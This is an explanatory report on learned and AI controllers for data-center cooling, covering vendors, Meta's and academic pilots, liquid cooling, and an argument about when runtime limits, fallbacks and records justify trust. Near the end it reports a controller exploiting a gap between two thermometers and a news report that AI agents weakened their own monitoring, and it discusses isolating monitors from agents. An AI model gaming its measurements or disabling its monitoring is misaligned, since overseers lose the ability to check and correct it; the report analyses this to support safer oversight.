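Trane now sells an AI product called "Trane Autonomous Control with Brainbox AI", according to its sales sheet (Trane, 2025). PHCPPros' *AI Propels New Trane Control System* describes it as a cloud service that adjusts buildings already equipped with Trane's Tracer SC+ controllers and needs no extra hardware. The name suggests that the AI comes from BrainBox AI, and Trane's descriptions don't show whether the product uses any of BCOOLER.

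The service sits on top of an ordinary control system, which suggests that a building could fall back on that system, as BCOOLER's sites did. Trane's public commitments on safety are more general. ACHR News' *Trane Technologies Launches BrainBox AI Lab* lists "Ethics & Guardrails" among the guiding principles of the company's research lab, a statement of intent that specifies no limit or override.

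For data centers, Trane (2025) announced a chiller plant application that packages complex programming in a simpler form. It sounds more like a ready-made sequence of operations than a learned policy. According to Trane Technologies' *What is Data Center Cooling?*, the company has since expanded into liquid cooling through LiquidStack, which makes equipment that cools chips directly.

### Phaidra

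Jim Gao took the idea to other industries. He co-founded Phaidra in Seattle in 2019 with Vedavyas Panneershelvam, a colleague from DeepMind, and Katie Hoffman, a former manager at the equipment maker Ingersoll Rand. By 2022 the company had raised $25 million and told Bloomberg that it had several Fortune 100 customers, in fields from pharmaceuticals to paper, but would not name them. Customers paid less than the value of the energy they saved.

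Phaidra claimed that its software could cut a plant's energy use by up to 30 percent, but it published no baseline for that figure. The same number appears as a forecast in an Intelligent CIO APAC report on a pilot at the data center operator STT GDC, where savings "are expected to increase" from 10 percent to as much as 30 percent as the model receives more data.

Google's software could reach its machines because Google had programmed some of its own industrial controllers, but Phaidra has to connect to other companies' equipment. *Phaidra raises $50M+ Series B to build AI agents* (TBPN Digest, 2025), an interview summary, reports that makers of older automation restrict access to the systems that supervise critical plants. It identifies custom integration with Siemens, Schneider Electric and others as Phaidra's main competitive advantage. If that is correct, much of what a customer pays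 for is the connection between the learned controller and the plant.

Sacra's company profile of Phaidra describes safeguards that resemble Google's. Phaidra's staff first catalog the plant's data and build a model of the plant. The AI then trains in shadow mode before it may control anything. Once it is live, it must stay within absolute limits, and operators can see each action with a confidence interval and switch to manual control. If the network fails or sensors drift, the plant returns to its original control sequences. The profile does not explain how Phaidra detects drift, and Phaidra's operating record has not become public to the extent that BCOOLER's has.

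The company has since turned toward AI data centers. It raised another $50 million in 2025, and its 2026 announcements name several partners:

- In March, Phaidra announced a method for steadying temperatures in liquid-cooled data centers, developed with Nvidia and the AI cloud company CoreWeave. Applied Digital, a data center developer, also took part.
- The same month, the data center services company Salute formed a partnership with Phaidra to help operators manage liquid cooling and continuous heavy loads, as Milburn (2026), in *Salute partners with Phaidra for scalable AI operations*, reported.
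- In August, InfraPartners agreed to combine its prefabricated data centers with Phaidra's controls, according to Phaidra's *News & announcements*.

These are partnerships and product announcements, not measured results. They also show a change in what Phaidra sells. By November 2026, Phaidra's *Maximize resilience and token throughput across your AI factory infrastructure* advertised more reliable operation and more AI output (a token is a unit of text that a model processes).

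The change makes commercial sense where the grid connection limits growth. A site that can draw 100 MW and has a PUE of 1.25 on its hottest afternoon can run 80 MW of computing. If better cooling control lowers that PUE to 1.20, the site can run 83.3 MW. But the saving has to hold on the hottest afternoon, and an annual average is a poor guide to that. At BCOOLER's sites, the savings were smallest during hot, busy hours.

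### Meta's simulator-trained controller

Meta (2022) built its simulator because one miscalculation on a live site could cause a loss of power. Most of the company's existing data centers use outside air for cooling. The air enters an upper floor, where equipment can mix it with warm exhaust, humidify it or cool it by evaporating water. Fans then push it down to the servers. The learned controller sets only the target for how much air the fans supply. Meta chose that setting because it largely determines the fans' energy use and, in hot or dry weather, how much water the equipment uses to treat the air.

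Training starts from a state that sensors recorded at a real site. The software tries different airflow settings in the simulator, which predicts the next state and a reward for each. The policy network then trains on the pairs of state and setting with the best rewards, learning to reproduce those choices. The simulator can also model weather that a site has never had, or a building too new to have any records.

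In 2021 Meta let the policy control airflow directly in one data center region. Over the next couple of years it used, on average, 20 percent less energy for the supply fans and 4 percent less water. Under the cubic law for fans, the energy saving needs only a small cut in airflow:

1 − 0.8^(1/3) ≈ 7 percent

The baseline was the airflow that the existing building management system would have set. Meta published a one-week comparison of the two settings but did not explain how it calculated the baseline for the whole pilot. If it calculated what the old rules would have set at each moment, the baseline and the pilot had exactly the same weather and server load. However, those rules respond to aisle temperature and air pressure, which the new controller had already changed, so the old system running alone might have set a different airflow.

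Meta reports that temperatures stayed within specification. It describes the limits on cold-aisle warming and air pressure that the policy had to respect, but not a fallback or an operator override.

Meta has since extended the method to its air-cooled data centers, according to its *Closed-Loop Cooling Explained* (2026). The article repeats the pilot's savings but gives no figure for the fleet. Most of Meta's newest AI data centers use liquid cooling. In 2024 the company planned to apply the method to its new AI sites from the design stage, but the 2026 article reports its use only at air-cooled data centers.

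### An offline-trained controller in production

Zhan and colleagues tested their offline-trained controller in two server rooms that hosted a large video-sharing website. In the larger, Room B, the servers drew about 610 kW and the air-cooling units about 37 kW. The cooling units' energy use fell from about 6.0 percent of the servers' energy use to 4.85 percent at best, a saving of about 1.2 kWh for every 100 kWh the servers used.

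Some of the comparisons are stronger than others. In May 2024 the policy ran four units in each room for three daytime periods of six and a half to seven and a half hours, and the ratio was 14 to 18 percent lower than under PID control on the two days before. The highest savings came later, when the policy ran every unit and the ratio fell by 21 percent over 24 hours in Room A and 20 percent over 55 hours in Room B. Those percentages compare October and November with the PID results from May, when the equipment and the incoming water may have been in a different condition.

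Two other tests make it likely that the effect was real. When the policy took over all the units that autumn, the ratio dropped while the server load and the water supply stayed steady. In the longest comparison, the policy ran four units in Room B for two weeks from June 17, and the PID controllers then ran them for two weeks from July 2. The ratio was lower under the policy at every level of server load. Alternating the controllers daily, as at BCOOLER's sites, would have reduced the influence of any gradual change between June and July.

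The policy saved energy mostly by slowing the fans and opening the water valves slightly wider. It ran on a server inside the data center, so it did not depend on a cloud connection, and it wrote its settings directly to the cooling units every five minutes. To avoid abrupt changes, the software averaged each new setting with the previous four, so a sudden change in the policy's output took 20 minutes to take full effect.

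The reward included temperature limits only as penalties. The description of the deployed software mentions no automatic return to PID control. The operator's main protection was the gradual handover of units, with PID controllers running the rest.

| | Meta | Zhan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What it controls | One airflow target | Fan speed and water valve of up to 11 units per room |
| Source of training data | Physics simulator, starting from recorded states | 15 to 20 months of records |
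| Baseline | Airflow target of the existing building management system | Default PID controllers |
| Duration | A couple of years from 2021, in one region | Over 2,000 hours in 2024, in two rooms |
| Result | 20 percent less supply fan energy, 4 percent less water | 14 to 21 percent less air-cooling energy per unit of server energy |
| Published as | Company engineering article | Conference paper with data for each test period |

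Neither result covers a chiller plant, so neither is directly comparable with Google's 30 percent or BCOOLER's 9 and 13 percent.

The two projects also bear on a dispute about method. Zhan and colleagues argue that policies trained in simulators can hardly be deployed in real data centers, because the simulators need so much calibration and still differ from the plant. Meta's pilot did deploy such a policy, though it controlled only one setting. Zhan and colleagues also consider it nearly impossible to interact with a real system during training, yet BCOOLER did so on two working plants, where people could tolerate small violations. Each of the three methods has worked under conditions that suited it, but nobody has compared them all on the same full-scale plant.

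### How much of the research reaches a real plant

These deployments are exceptions. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, a review from September 2026, screened about 194 papers and classified 63 of them. Of the 28 that mainly concerned control, 18 tested their method only in simulation, and 5 reached physical hardware or a production facility. The review concludes that evidence from deployment lags behind the sophistication of the algorithms.

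One person classified the papers from their abstracts alone, so a few may be in the wrong category, but moving two or three would not change the overall pattern. The review would also miss commercial systems whose owners publish nothing, so it is a better measure of public evidence than of use.

The reported savings do not show which method is better. The review cites an earlier survey in which savings ranged from about 5 to 90 percent for simple heuristics and from 2 to 89 percent for machine learning. Ranges that wide mostly reflect differences in baselines and test conditions. None of the 28 control papers accounted for water withdrawal, so Meta's 4 percent figure for water is unusual.

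New simulations continue to show large savings. Penn State software whose agent trains in a virtual data center could cut cooling energy by 25 percent, according to *New software could cut cooling energy use by 25% in data centers* (Tkacik, 2026). That estimate is about six times the saving in the digital twin of Zhang and colleagues, who note that wider tests on real data centers are still necessary.

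### What liquid-cooled AI hardware changes

AI servers produce more heat in less space. *DCoPilot* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a projection that AI training will raise average rack power from 8 kW to 30 kW by 2027. The chips' power also swings between idle and peak within a single training step, which leaves the cooling system less time to respond.

In a liquid-cooled rack, the coolant's temperature rise follows from the heat and the flow:

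rise in °C = heat in kW / (4.2 × flow in liters per second)

The 4.2 is for plain water. Meta uses a mixture of water and glycol, which holds somewhat less heat.

A hypothetical rack draws 40 kW when idle and 120 kW at full load, with 2 liters of water flowing through it each second. The water warms by about 5°C when the rack is idle and 14°C at full load. When a job takes the rack from idle to full load, the water leaving it becomes about 9°C hotter, and most of that change can happen within seconds. If the pump stops while the rack and its pipes hold 50 liters, full load heats that water by 10°C in less than 20 seconds, ignoring the heat that the metal absorbs.

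A controller that acts every five minutes, like Google's in 2018 or BCOOLER, cannot respond to either event. Fast local controllers have to adjust the pumps and valves, and hardware has to handle a pump failure. The learned controller can still set the local controllers' targets, but it must leave enough spare cooling for a jump in load that may come before its next decision. It could leave less spare cooling if the software that schedules computing jobs gave it advance notice. Zhan and colleagues' averaging over five decisions would work poorly here because it delays the response by design.

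The outdoor equipment still changes slowly enough for this kind of control. *LC-Opt*, a simulation of the Frontier supercomputer's cooling, divides the work accordingly. One group of learned agents adjusts coolant temperature, flow and valves at the cabinets, and another sets the temperature of the water returning from the cooling towers. *LC-Opt* trains the two groups separately because joint training worked badly at Frontier's scale. But the tower agents' reward counts only the towers' power, while the cabinet agents' reward depends on server temperature. A tower agent can therefore earn a reward for warmer water that makes the cabinets harder to cool.

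Jadhav and Liu (2026), in *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*, used a year of Frontier's operating records. They trained a model to predict the power used by cooling and other supporting equipment, then counted any power above the prediction as waste, which totaled about 85 MWh for 2023. They estimated that small changes, such as coolant up to 1.5°C warmer or flow reduced by up to 10 percent, could have recovered as much as 96 percent of it, but nobody applied these changes to the plant.

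The supposed waste of 85 MWh is small for such a machine. Frontier averaged about 12 MW of computing at a PUE of about 1.05, so its overhead was roughly 5,300 MWh, and 85 MWh is 1.6 percent of that. Even this amount may be model error rather than waste. The model's average error on test data was 0.026 MW, and if half of that error comes from predictions that are too low, it would produce about 110 MWh of apparent waste in a year. The replay also kept the temperature of the returning coolant fixed when it raised the supply temperature or cut the flow, although real coolant would have come back warmer.

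Frontier's figures suggest that a controller can save less energy at efficient liquid-cooled sites. The case for learned control there depends more on whether it can keep temperatures steady when loads change quickly, and the public evidence for that comes mainly from simulations and vendors' announcements.

### Language models in the control loop

Li and colleagues' system, DCoPilot, uses a language model to write the reward function for learned controllers. The language model does not choose the settings itself because, they warn, it may invent a risky action and cause an outage. The controllers train on the reward in simulation, for a range of server densities and temperature limits. A second network, called a hypernetwork, learns from these controllers to produce the weights of a suitable policy for any combination within the range. When an operator adds servers or a tenant negotiates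 a new temperature limit, the hypernetwork can supply a new policy without days of retraining.

In simulations of air-cooled data centers, Li and colleagues' system, DCoPilot, kept average temperature violations below 0.2°C, compared with 0.77 to 8.78°C for competing methods that also used language models. In a simulated 40-day run with two specification changes, ordinary learned controllers exceeded their temperature limits by up to 4°C while they retrained, whereas DCoPilot's violations stayed close to zero.

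If a language model writes a bad reward, the resulting policy can still be harmful. But people can read the reward and test the policy before it controls anything, whereas they have only minutes to catch a mistake when a model chooses settings directly. The guarantee also doesn't cover conditions outside the training range. For example, the hypernetwork would have to extrapolate for a rack denser than any in the simulations.

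Li and colleagues point out that manual control also fails. In October 2023, during a planned upgrade at an Equinix data center in Singapore, staff misconfigured the chilled water system. The servers overheated and banking services went down.

*LC-Opt* lets a language model choose settings, but only in simulation. The researchers first train an ordinary reinforcement learning policy and record its decisions. They then train a language model to imitate those decisions and explain them in words, hoping that operators will trust a controller that gives reasons. The explanation may not be the real reason for an action, because the first policy's decisions came with no explanations for the model to learn from. *LC-Opt* also tests decision trees, which imitate the policy through a series of comparisons, such as whether a temperature is above a threshold. An operator can follow these comparisons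 to see exactly why the tree chose a setting.

In the commercial use closest to these proposals, the AI advises staff. In September 2026, Aligned Data Centers deployed Prism, which Phaidra describes as an AI assistant that gives insights to operators and technicians. Phaidra's separate control agents operate the cooling equipment.

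## When these safeguards justify trust in an optimizer

Trusting an AI cooling controller can mean trusting the learned policy, the limits around it, or the whole system, including its operators. The policy deserves trust if it would choose acceptable settings without the limits. The limits deserve trust if they stop dangerous instructions and catch dangerous readings whatever the policy chooses. The whole system deserves trust if the servers stay cool, even if people sometimes have to repair the policy or the limits.

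BCOOLER's early networks often ignored the settings and would have made a poor controller, but software would still have kept every chiller setpoint between 40 and 52°F. The limits also had faults, which people had to find and fix. The trials therefore support trust in the whole system more than in the policy or the original limits alone.

### The case for containing a policy nobody can inspect

Nobody can read the weights of ten neural networks and work out which settings they will lead to on an unusually hot day. The strongest argument for Google's design accepts this. It holds that such a policy may run a plant if its surroundings prevent serious harm, such as ruined servers or a long outage. It has four premises:

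1. People can write the serious harms as limits on quantities that sensors measure.
2. Harm develops more slowly than the checks and the failover act.
3. A safe fallback exists, and it works when the plant needs it.
4. The optimizer can't alter its checks or act on anything except its listed setpoints.

If all four are true, a bad policy can waste energy but can't do serious harm.

Engineers make the same argument about aircraft. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a turn, and the aircraft dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Software detected the coming collision, leveled the wings and pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. This didn't depend on why the pilot had stopped flying properly. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, which recounts the event, explains that a verified mechanism of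 this kind guarantees safety "regardless of the chosen primary controller", whether a person or a program, as long as the real system behaves as modeled.

These safety checks suit a controller that keeps changing, because engineers don't have to verify them again after each change. DeepMind's software retrained BCOOLER's networks every day, so any inspection of the networks would have been out of date by the next day. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* also recommends enforcing safety during operation, as a complement to testing, when a learned system can't be completely verified.

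*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* also cautions that checks do not remove the need for some confidence in the controller itself. If the checks miss 1 harmful instruction in 200, a policy that proposes one every day gets one through about every seven months, compared with about every two centuries for a policy that proposes one a year.

### Harms that sensors can measure

Overheating is the main danger to the servers, and thermometers at their intakes measure it directly. A limit on intake temperature detects overheating whatever the cause, whether the policy runs too few pumps or fails in a way nobody anticipated.

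However, temperatures can stay normal while a plant loses its ability to cope with the next problem. Mainali (2026), in *The Hidden Signals Inside a Liquid-Cooling System*, warns that component temperatures can remain stable even when a system is about to fail, for example because a filter is clogging. Suppose a pump normally supplies the required flow at 60 percent of full speed, but needs 90 percent once the filter clogs. The chips stay equally cool, but the pump can now raise the flow by only about a ninth, down from about two thirds, so a sudden increase in computing may overheat them.

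Other harms depend on a combination of readings or on the order of events. In *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, a study of the Large Hadron Collider, Sakharov (2026) argues that safety does not in general reduce to separate thresholds on a few variables, and that moving from one safe state to another can be unsafe. A cooling failure at a CyrusOne data center in Aurora, Illinois, in November 2025 began with such a change. Staff and contractors had switched the cooling towers to a new operating mode for cold weather without following protocol, and higher temperatures then overwhelmed the cooling system, according to Bloomberg's reporting in Carrier Management (2025).

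Engineers can write limits for many of these cases. An alarm that goes off when a pump has to run too fast for a given flow would reveal the clogged filter, and a rule can require one mode of cooling to reach full capacity before another shuts down. But engineers can do this only for dangers they have thought of. Sakharov notes that when an electrical fault damaged the collider in 2008, helium escaped much faster than in the worst case an earlier risk analysis had considered. The first premise is strong for overheating, because a limit on intake temperature covers unforeseen causes too. It is weaker for worn equipment and lost reserves, which need their own limits or inspections.

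### Whether harm is slow enough

Two failures at data centers that host Google's cloud services show how long overheating can take. Google's incident reports do not mention AI control in either case, so the failures are evidence only about the buildings. In London in July 2022, several redundant cooling systems failed at once in extreme heat, and engineers shut down the servers about three and a half hours after the first alert (Google Cloud, 2022). In July 2026, an electrical fault stopped the chilled water pumps at a third-party site in the Netherlands, and the hall took about two hours to reach 44°C (Google Cloud, 2026). A controller that acts every five minutes would have completed about 25 cycles in that time. A poor setpoint usually removes only part of the cooling, so it should do harm more slowly than stopped pumps.

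The time is useful only if a person or an automatic system responds. At the Dutch site, remote monitoring of a storage system raised a high-temperature alert eight minutes after the fault. But according to Google, the engineers' alert about rising temperatures in the hall came 80 minutes after the fault. By then, six storage clusters had already shut themselves down because of the heat. Google has since planned earlier warnings and more automatic shutdown.

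The second premise is reasonable for air-cooled halls because Google's automatic failover doesn't depend on an engineer reading an alert, provided the monitoring uses the right thermometers and the limit leaves time to recover. It doesn't hold for liquid-cooled racks that can overheat in seconds, which need fast local controls to protect them.

### Whether the fallback works

BCOOLER's alternating trials showed that the ordinary rules can take over in normal conditions. Nobody had formally proved the rules safe, but a backup may not need such a proof. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proved that checks during operation can keep a system safe even if nobody has verified the backup controller beforehand. In one case study, F-16s flying in groups avoided colliding with each other even though the neural networks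 controlling them occasionally issued unsafe commands.

Control rules can't keep a building cool if the cooling equipment has stopped. At the Dutch site, the chiller controller went offline, backup power failed on one side, and construction work had made the redundant cooling source unavailable. Staff had to switch the pumps to manual operation to restart the flow of water. Turning off an AI controller would not have helped there, or in London, where the redundant systems failed together. Servers produce heat for as long as they run, so the last resort is to turn them off, which protects the hardware but causes an outage.

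People also make mistakes when they run a plant or respond to an emergency. CyrusOne attributed the failure in Aurora that took down CME Group's financial markets for more than ten hours to human error, according to Energy Connects' *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025). In London, engineers meant to route internal traffic away from the affected zone but accidentally routed it away from all three zones in the region, which spread the disruption.

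All of these failures could happen in a plant that has never used AI, so it is fair to require only that the fallback be as good as the control the plant had before. But the AI could still make the plant less safe by causing too many handovers. If 1 handover in 100 fails and the AI causes one handover a month, the plant will have an extra failed handover about every eight years. The third premise therefore depends partly on how often handovers happen, which Google has not disclosed.

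### What the optimizer can change

BCOOLER could send a plant only twelve settings, each a number from a known range. Its networks supplied predictions, and ordinary code chose the settings, so even a badly wrong prediction could not become an instruction to delete a limit. The local control systems in Google's data centers add a separate check. Sakharov describes a similar separation in the ATLAS detector at the Large Hadron Collider, where the safety system works independently of the ordinary detector controls and can override them.

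An optimizer can still affect its checks indirectly. Its settings change the readings that the monitoring uses, and BCOOLER learned to exploit the difference between two thermometers. People may also loosen the limits because of the optimizer's results, as Trane and the DeepMind team did several times. Luo and colleagues report that people changed the software that turns BCOOLER's settings into equipment commands several times during the live experiment. A mistake in such a change could give a controller more access than anyone intended.

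Operators can deal with these problems through ordinary engineering. They can install independent sensors, require a named person to approve each change to a limit, and test the controller's permissions after every software update. BCOOLER also could not plan around such measures, because nothing in its networks' inputs or outputs described the software monitoring it. For a controller of this kind, the fourth premise is the best supported.

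Trust based on these safeguards is much harder to defend for a general-purpose AI agent that writes and runs code, mainly because its actions are harder to check. Google's 2018 software already had billions of possible actions, but each was a list of setpoints, which software can compare with limits. A command on a computer may edit a file, change permissions or start another program, and its effect depends on what else is on that computer. Engineers can't list the safe commands as they can list the permitted water temperatures, and the agent may be able to edit the program that monitors it. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents had weakened their own monitoring during routine tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

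Anyone applying the cooling argument to such an agent has to make the fourth premise true first. They could run the monitor on a separate machine that the agent can't write to, and restrict the agent to a short list of operations. Shortening the list makes the agent more like a cooling controller but also reduces what it can do.

### What years of safe operation show

A second argument for trust is that if the policy were dangerous, the danger would have become obvious by now. Gamble and Gao reported safe operation in 2018, and Google was still using the system in 2025.

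When the limits work, however, a plant's operating record doesn't show whether its policy is good or bad. Suppose one policy never proposes a harmful setting, while another proposes one in every 1,000 decisions and the local control system stops them all. Both plants would have a perfect record after a year. The difference would appear only in the log of rejected instructions, which would show about 105 rejections for the second policy if it made about 105,000 decisions that year.

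Even that log could mislead if the controller works like BCOOLER, which removes forbidden candidates before it chooses. The local system might then have nothing to reject, even if the networks rated a forbidden setting highest every time. Engineers could check for this by recording what the controller would have chosen if each limit had been looser, though this record would not show how the plant would have responded.

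A more modest claim is that the policy, limits and operators together have kept the plants safe. Testing it requires the number of plants, the hours they spent under AI control and the number of times something went wrong. Suppose ten plants had run for eight years without a serious accident. When nothing has gone wrong in n plant-years, a standard approximation puts the highest accident rate still plausible at 95 percent confidence at

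3 / n = 3 / 80, or one accident in about 27 plant-years

For ten plants together, that would still allow an accident every two to three years. Google has not published the actual number of plants, nor any count of violations, failovers or overrides. Its explanation of the London outage gives no reason to suspect AI control, but the company has not disclosed whether the site used it, so outsiders can't tell whether that site belongs in the AI's operating record.

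The system's improving results and the operators' continued use of it are evidence that the policy is competent in familiar conditions. A controller could hardly save about 30 percent of cooling energy per ton over a year, within narrow limits, if its predictions were usually wrong. The operators could return to the ordinary rules at any time, and they probably would have done so for good if they had needed to rescue the plant every week. This record is weaker evidence about rare conditions, because operators who save energy every day have a reason to keep the system on and may never have seen its worst decision. It provides almost no evidence about how the policy would act without its limits.

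### Which records would justify wider limits

Gamble and Gao wrote that Google would expand the limits "as the technology matures". They did not define maturity or describe the evidence Google would require.

Research on self-driving cars gives some idea of how much a past safety record is worth in new conditions. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a car that has driven safely in a city in winter and will now drive there in summer. An assessor is 90 percent confident that summer driving is no more dangerous. In the paper's numerical example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones. With 200 summer scenarios already complete, the 1,000 winter ones raise confidence that the car meets its safety target from 84.4 to 89.9 percent, and further winter driving adds little.

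Even a small doubt about whether a new setting is as safe as the old one can add a lot of testing. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) calculates how many fatality-free miles are needed to show, with 95 percent confidence, that a car causes no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in a new city. If the new city is certainly no worse than the old one, 69 million fatality-free miles in the old city are enough. If that is only 99 percent certain, the car also needs about 19 million fatality-free miles in the new city.

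Wider cooling limits are a harder case than either of these. Both calculations start from a strong belief that the new conditions are no more dangerous than the old ones, but wider limits often bring the plant closer to a point where something can go wrong. Years of operation with chilled water at up to 45°F provide little evidence about 47°F.

Aircraft manufacturers face a related problem, because no test program can cover the decades a new model will fly. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) suggests that certification needs only enough evidence to cover, say, the first six months with a small fleet. Safe flights then provide evidence for the next six months with a larger fleet. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a formal version for self-driving cars, in which each stage of deployment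 depends on a conservative prediction for a limited period ahead. This reasoning could justify running Google's controller for longer, or at more plants of the same kind, under the same limits. It doesn't justify wider limits by itself, because they would change how the plant runs, whereas the aircraft keep flying in much the same way.

If operators treat every uneventful period as permission for the next change, they may lose their safety margin without noticing. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) calls this practical drift. In its example, an airport shortens the time aircraft spend on a runway in good weather so that more can use it. If nothing goes wrong, people stop seeing the change as a departure from the original safety case, and they may relax another safeguard. A cooling plant could move from 45°F to 46°F and then to 47°F in the same way, and each step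 would leave less time to recover.

The records therefore need to show how much margin remains, and not only that no accident has happened. *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (2022) recommends a stage of testing that looks for the boundaries of acceptable performance instead of merely confirming that the system works. On a cooling plant, operators could supervise a short test just beyond one existing limit, in mild weather and with spare machines ready. The changes in this table are hypothetical:

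| Change | Records to collect first | Reason to reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Colder tower water | Prediction errors near the old minimum in each season, and a supervised test below it | Ice on the towers, or errors that grow beyond the old minimum |
| Warmer chilled water | Recent thermometer calibrations, and planned failovers that start at the old maximum | Intake air that warms faster after a failover than it did in the tests |
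| AI control of how many chillers run | The controller's logged choices, compared with the demand that followed over the next two hours | A shortage of cooling, or too many chiller starts |

Operators can collect the chiller record without risk. The building's demand for cooling depends only slightly on which chillers are running, so they can keep running the plant on the old rules, log which chillers the controller would have chosen, and check whether those chillers could have met the demand.

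Operators need to test the fallback before letting the optimizer use warmer chilled water. In the earlier example of a server room with a 27°C limit, failover began at 24°C, which left ten minutes for the ordinary control rules to restore cooling. If the room is already at 25°C when failover begins because the water is warmer, only five minutes remain. If planned failovers have taken eight minutes, the change is unsafe, even after years without an incident.

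Tested safeguards can also let operators run a plant in more demanding states than they could otherwise risk, as Sakharov argues they do at the collider. Google may have records that would justify doing the same at its data centers, but it has not published them or disclosed whether it has widened the limits since 2018.
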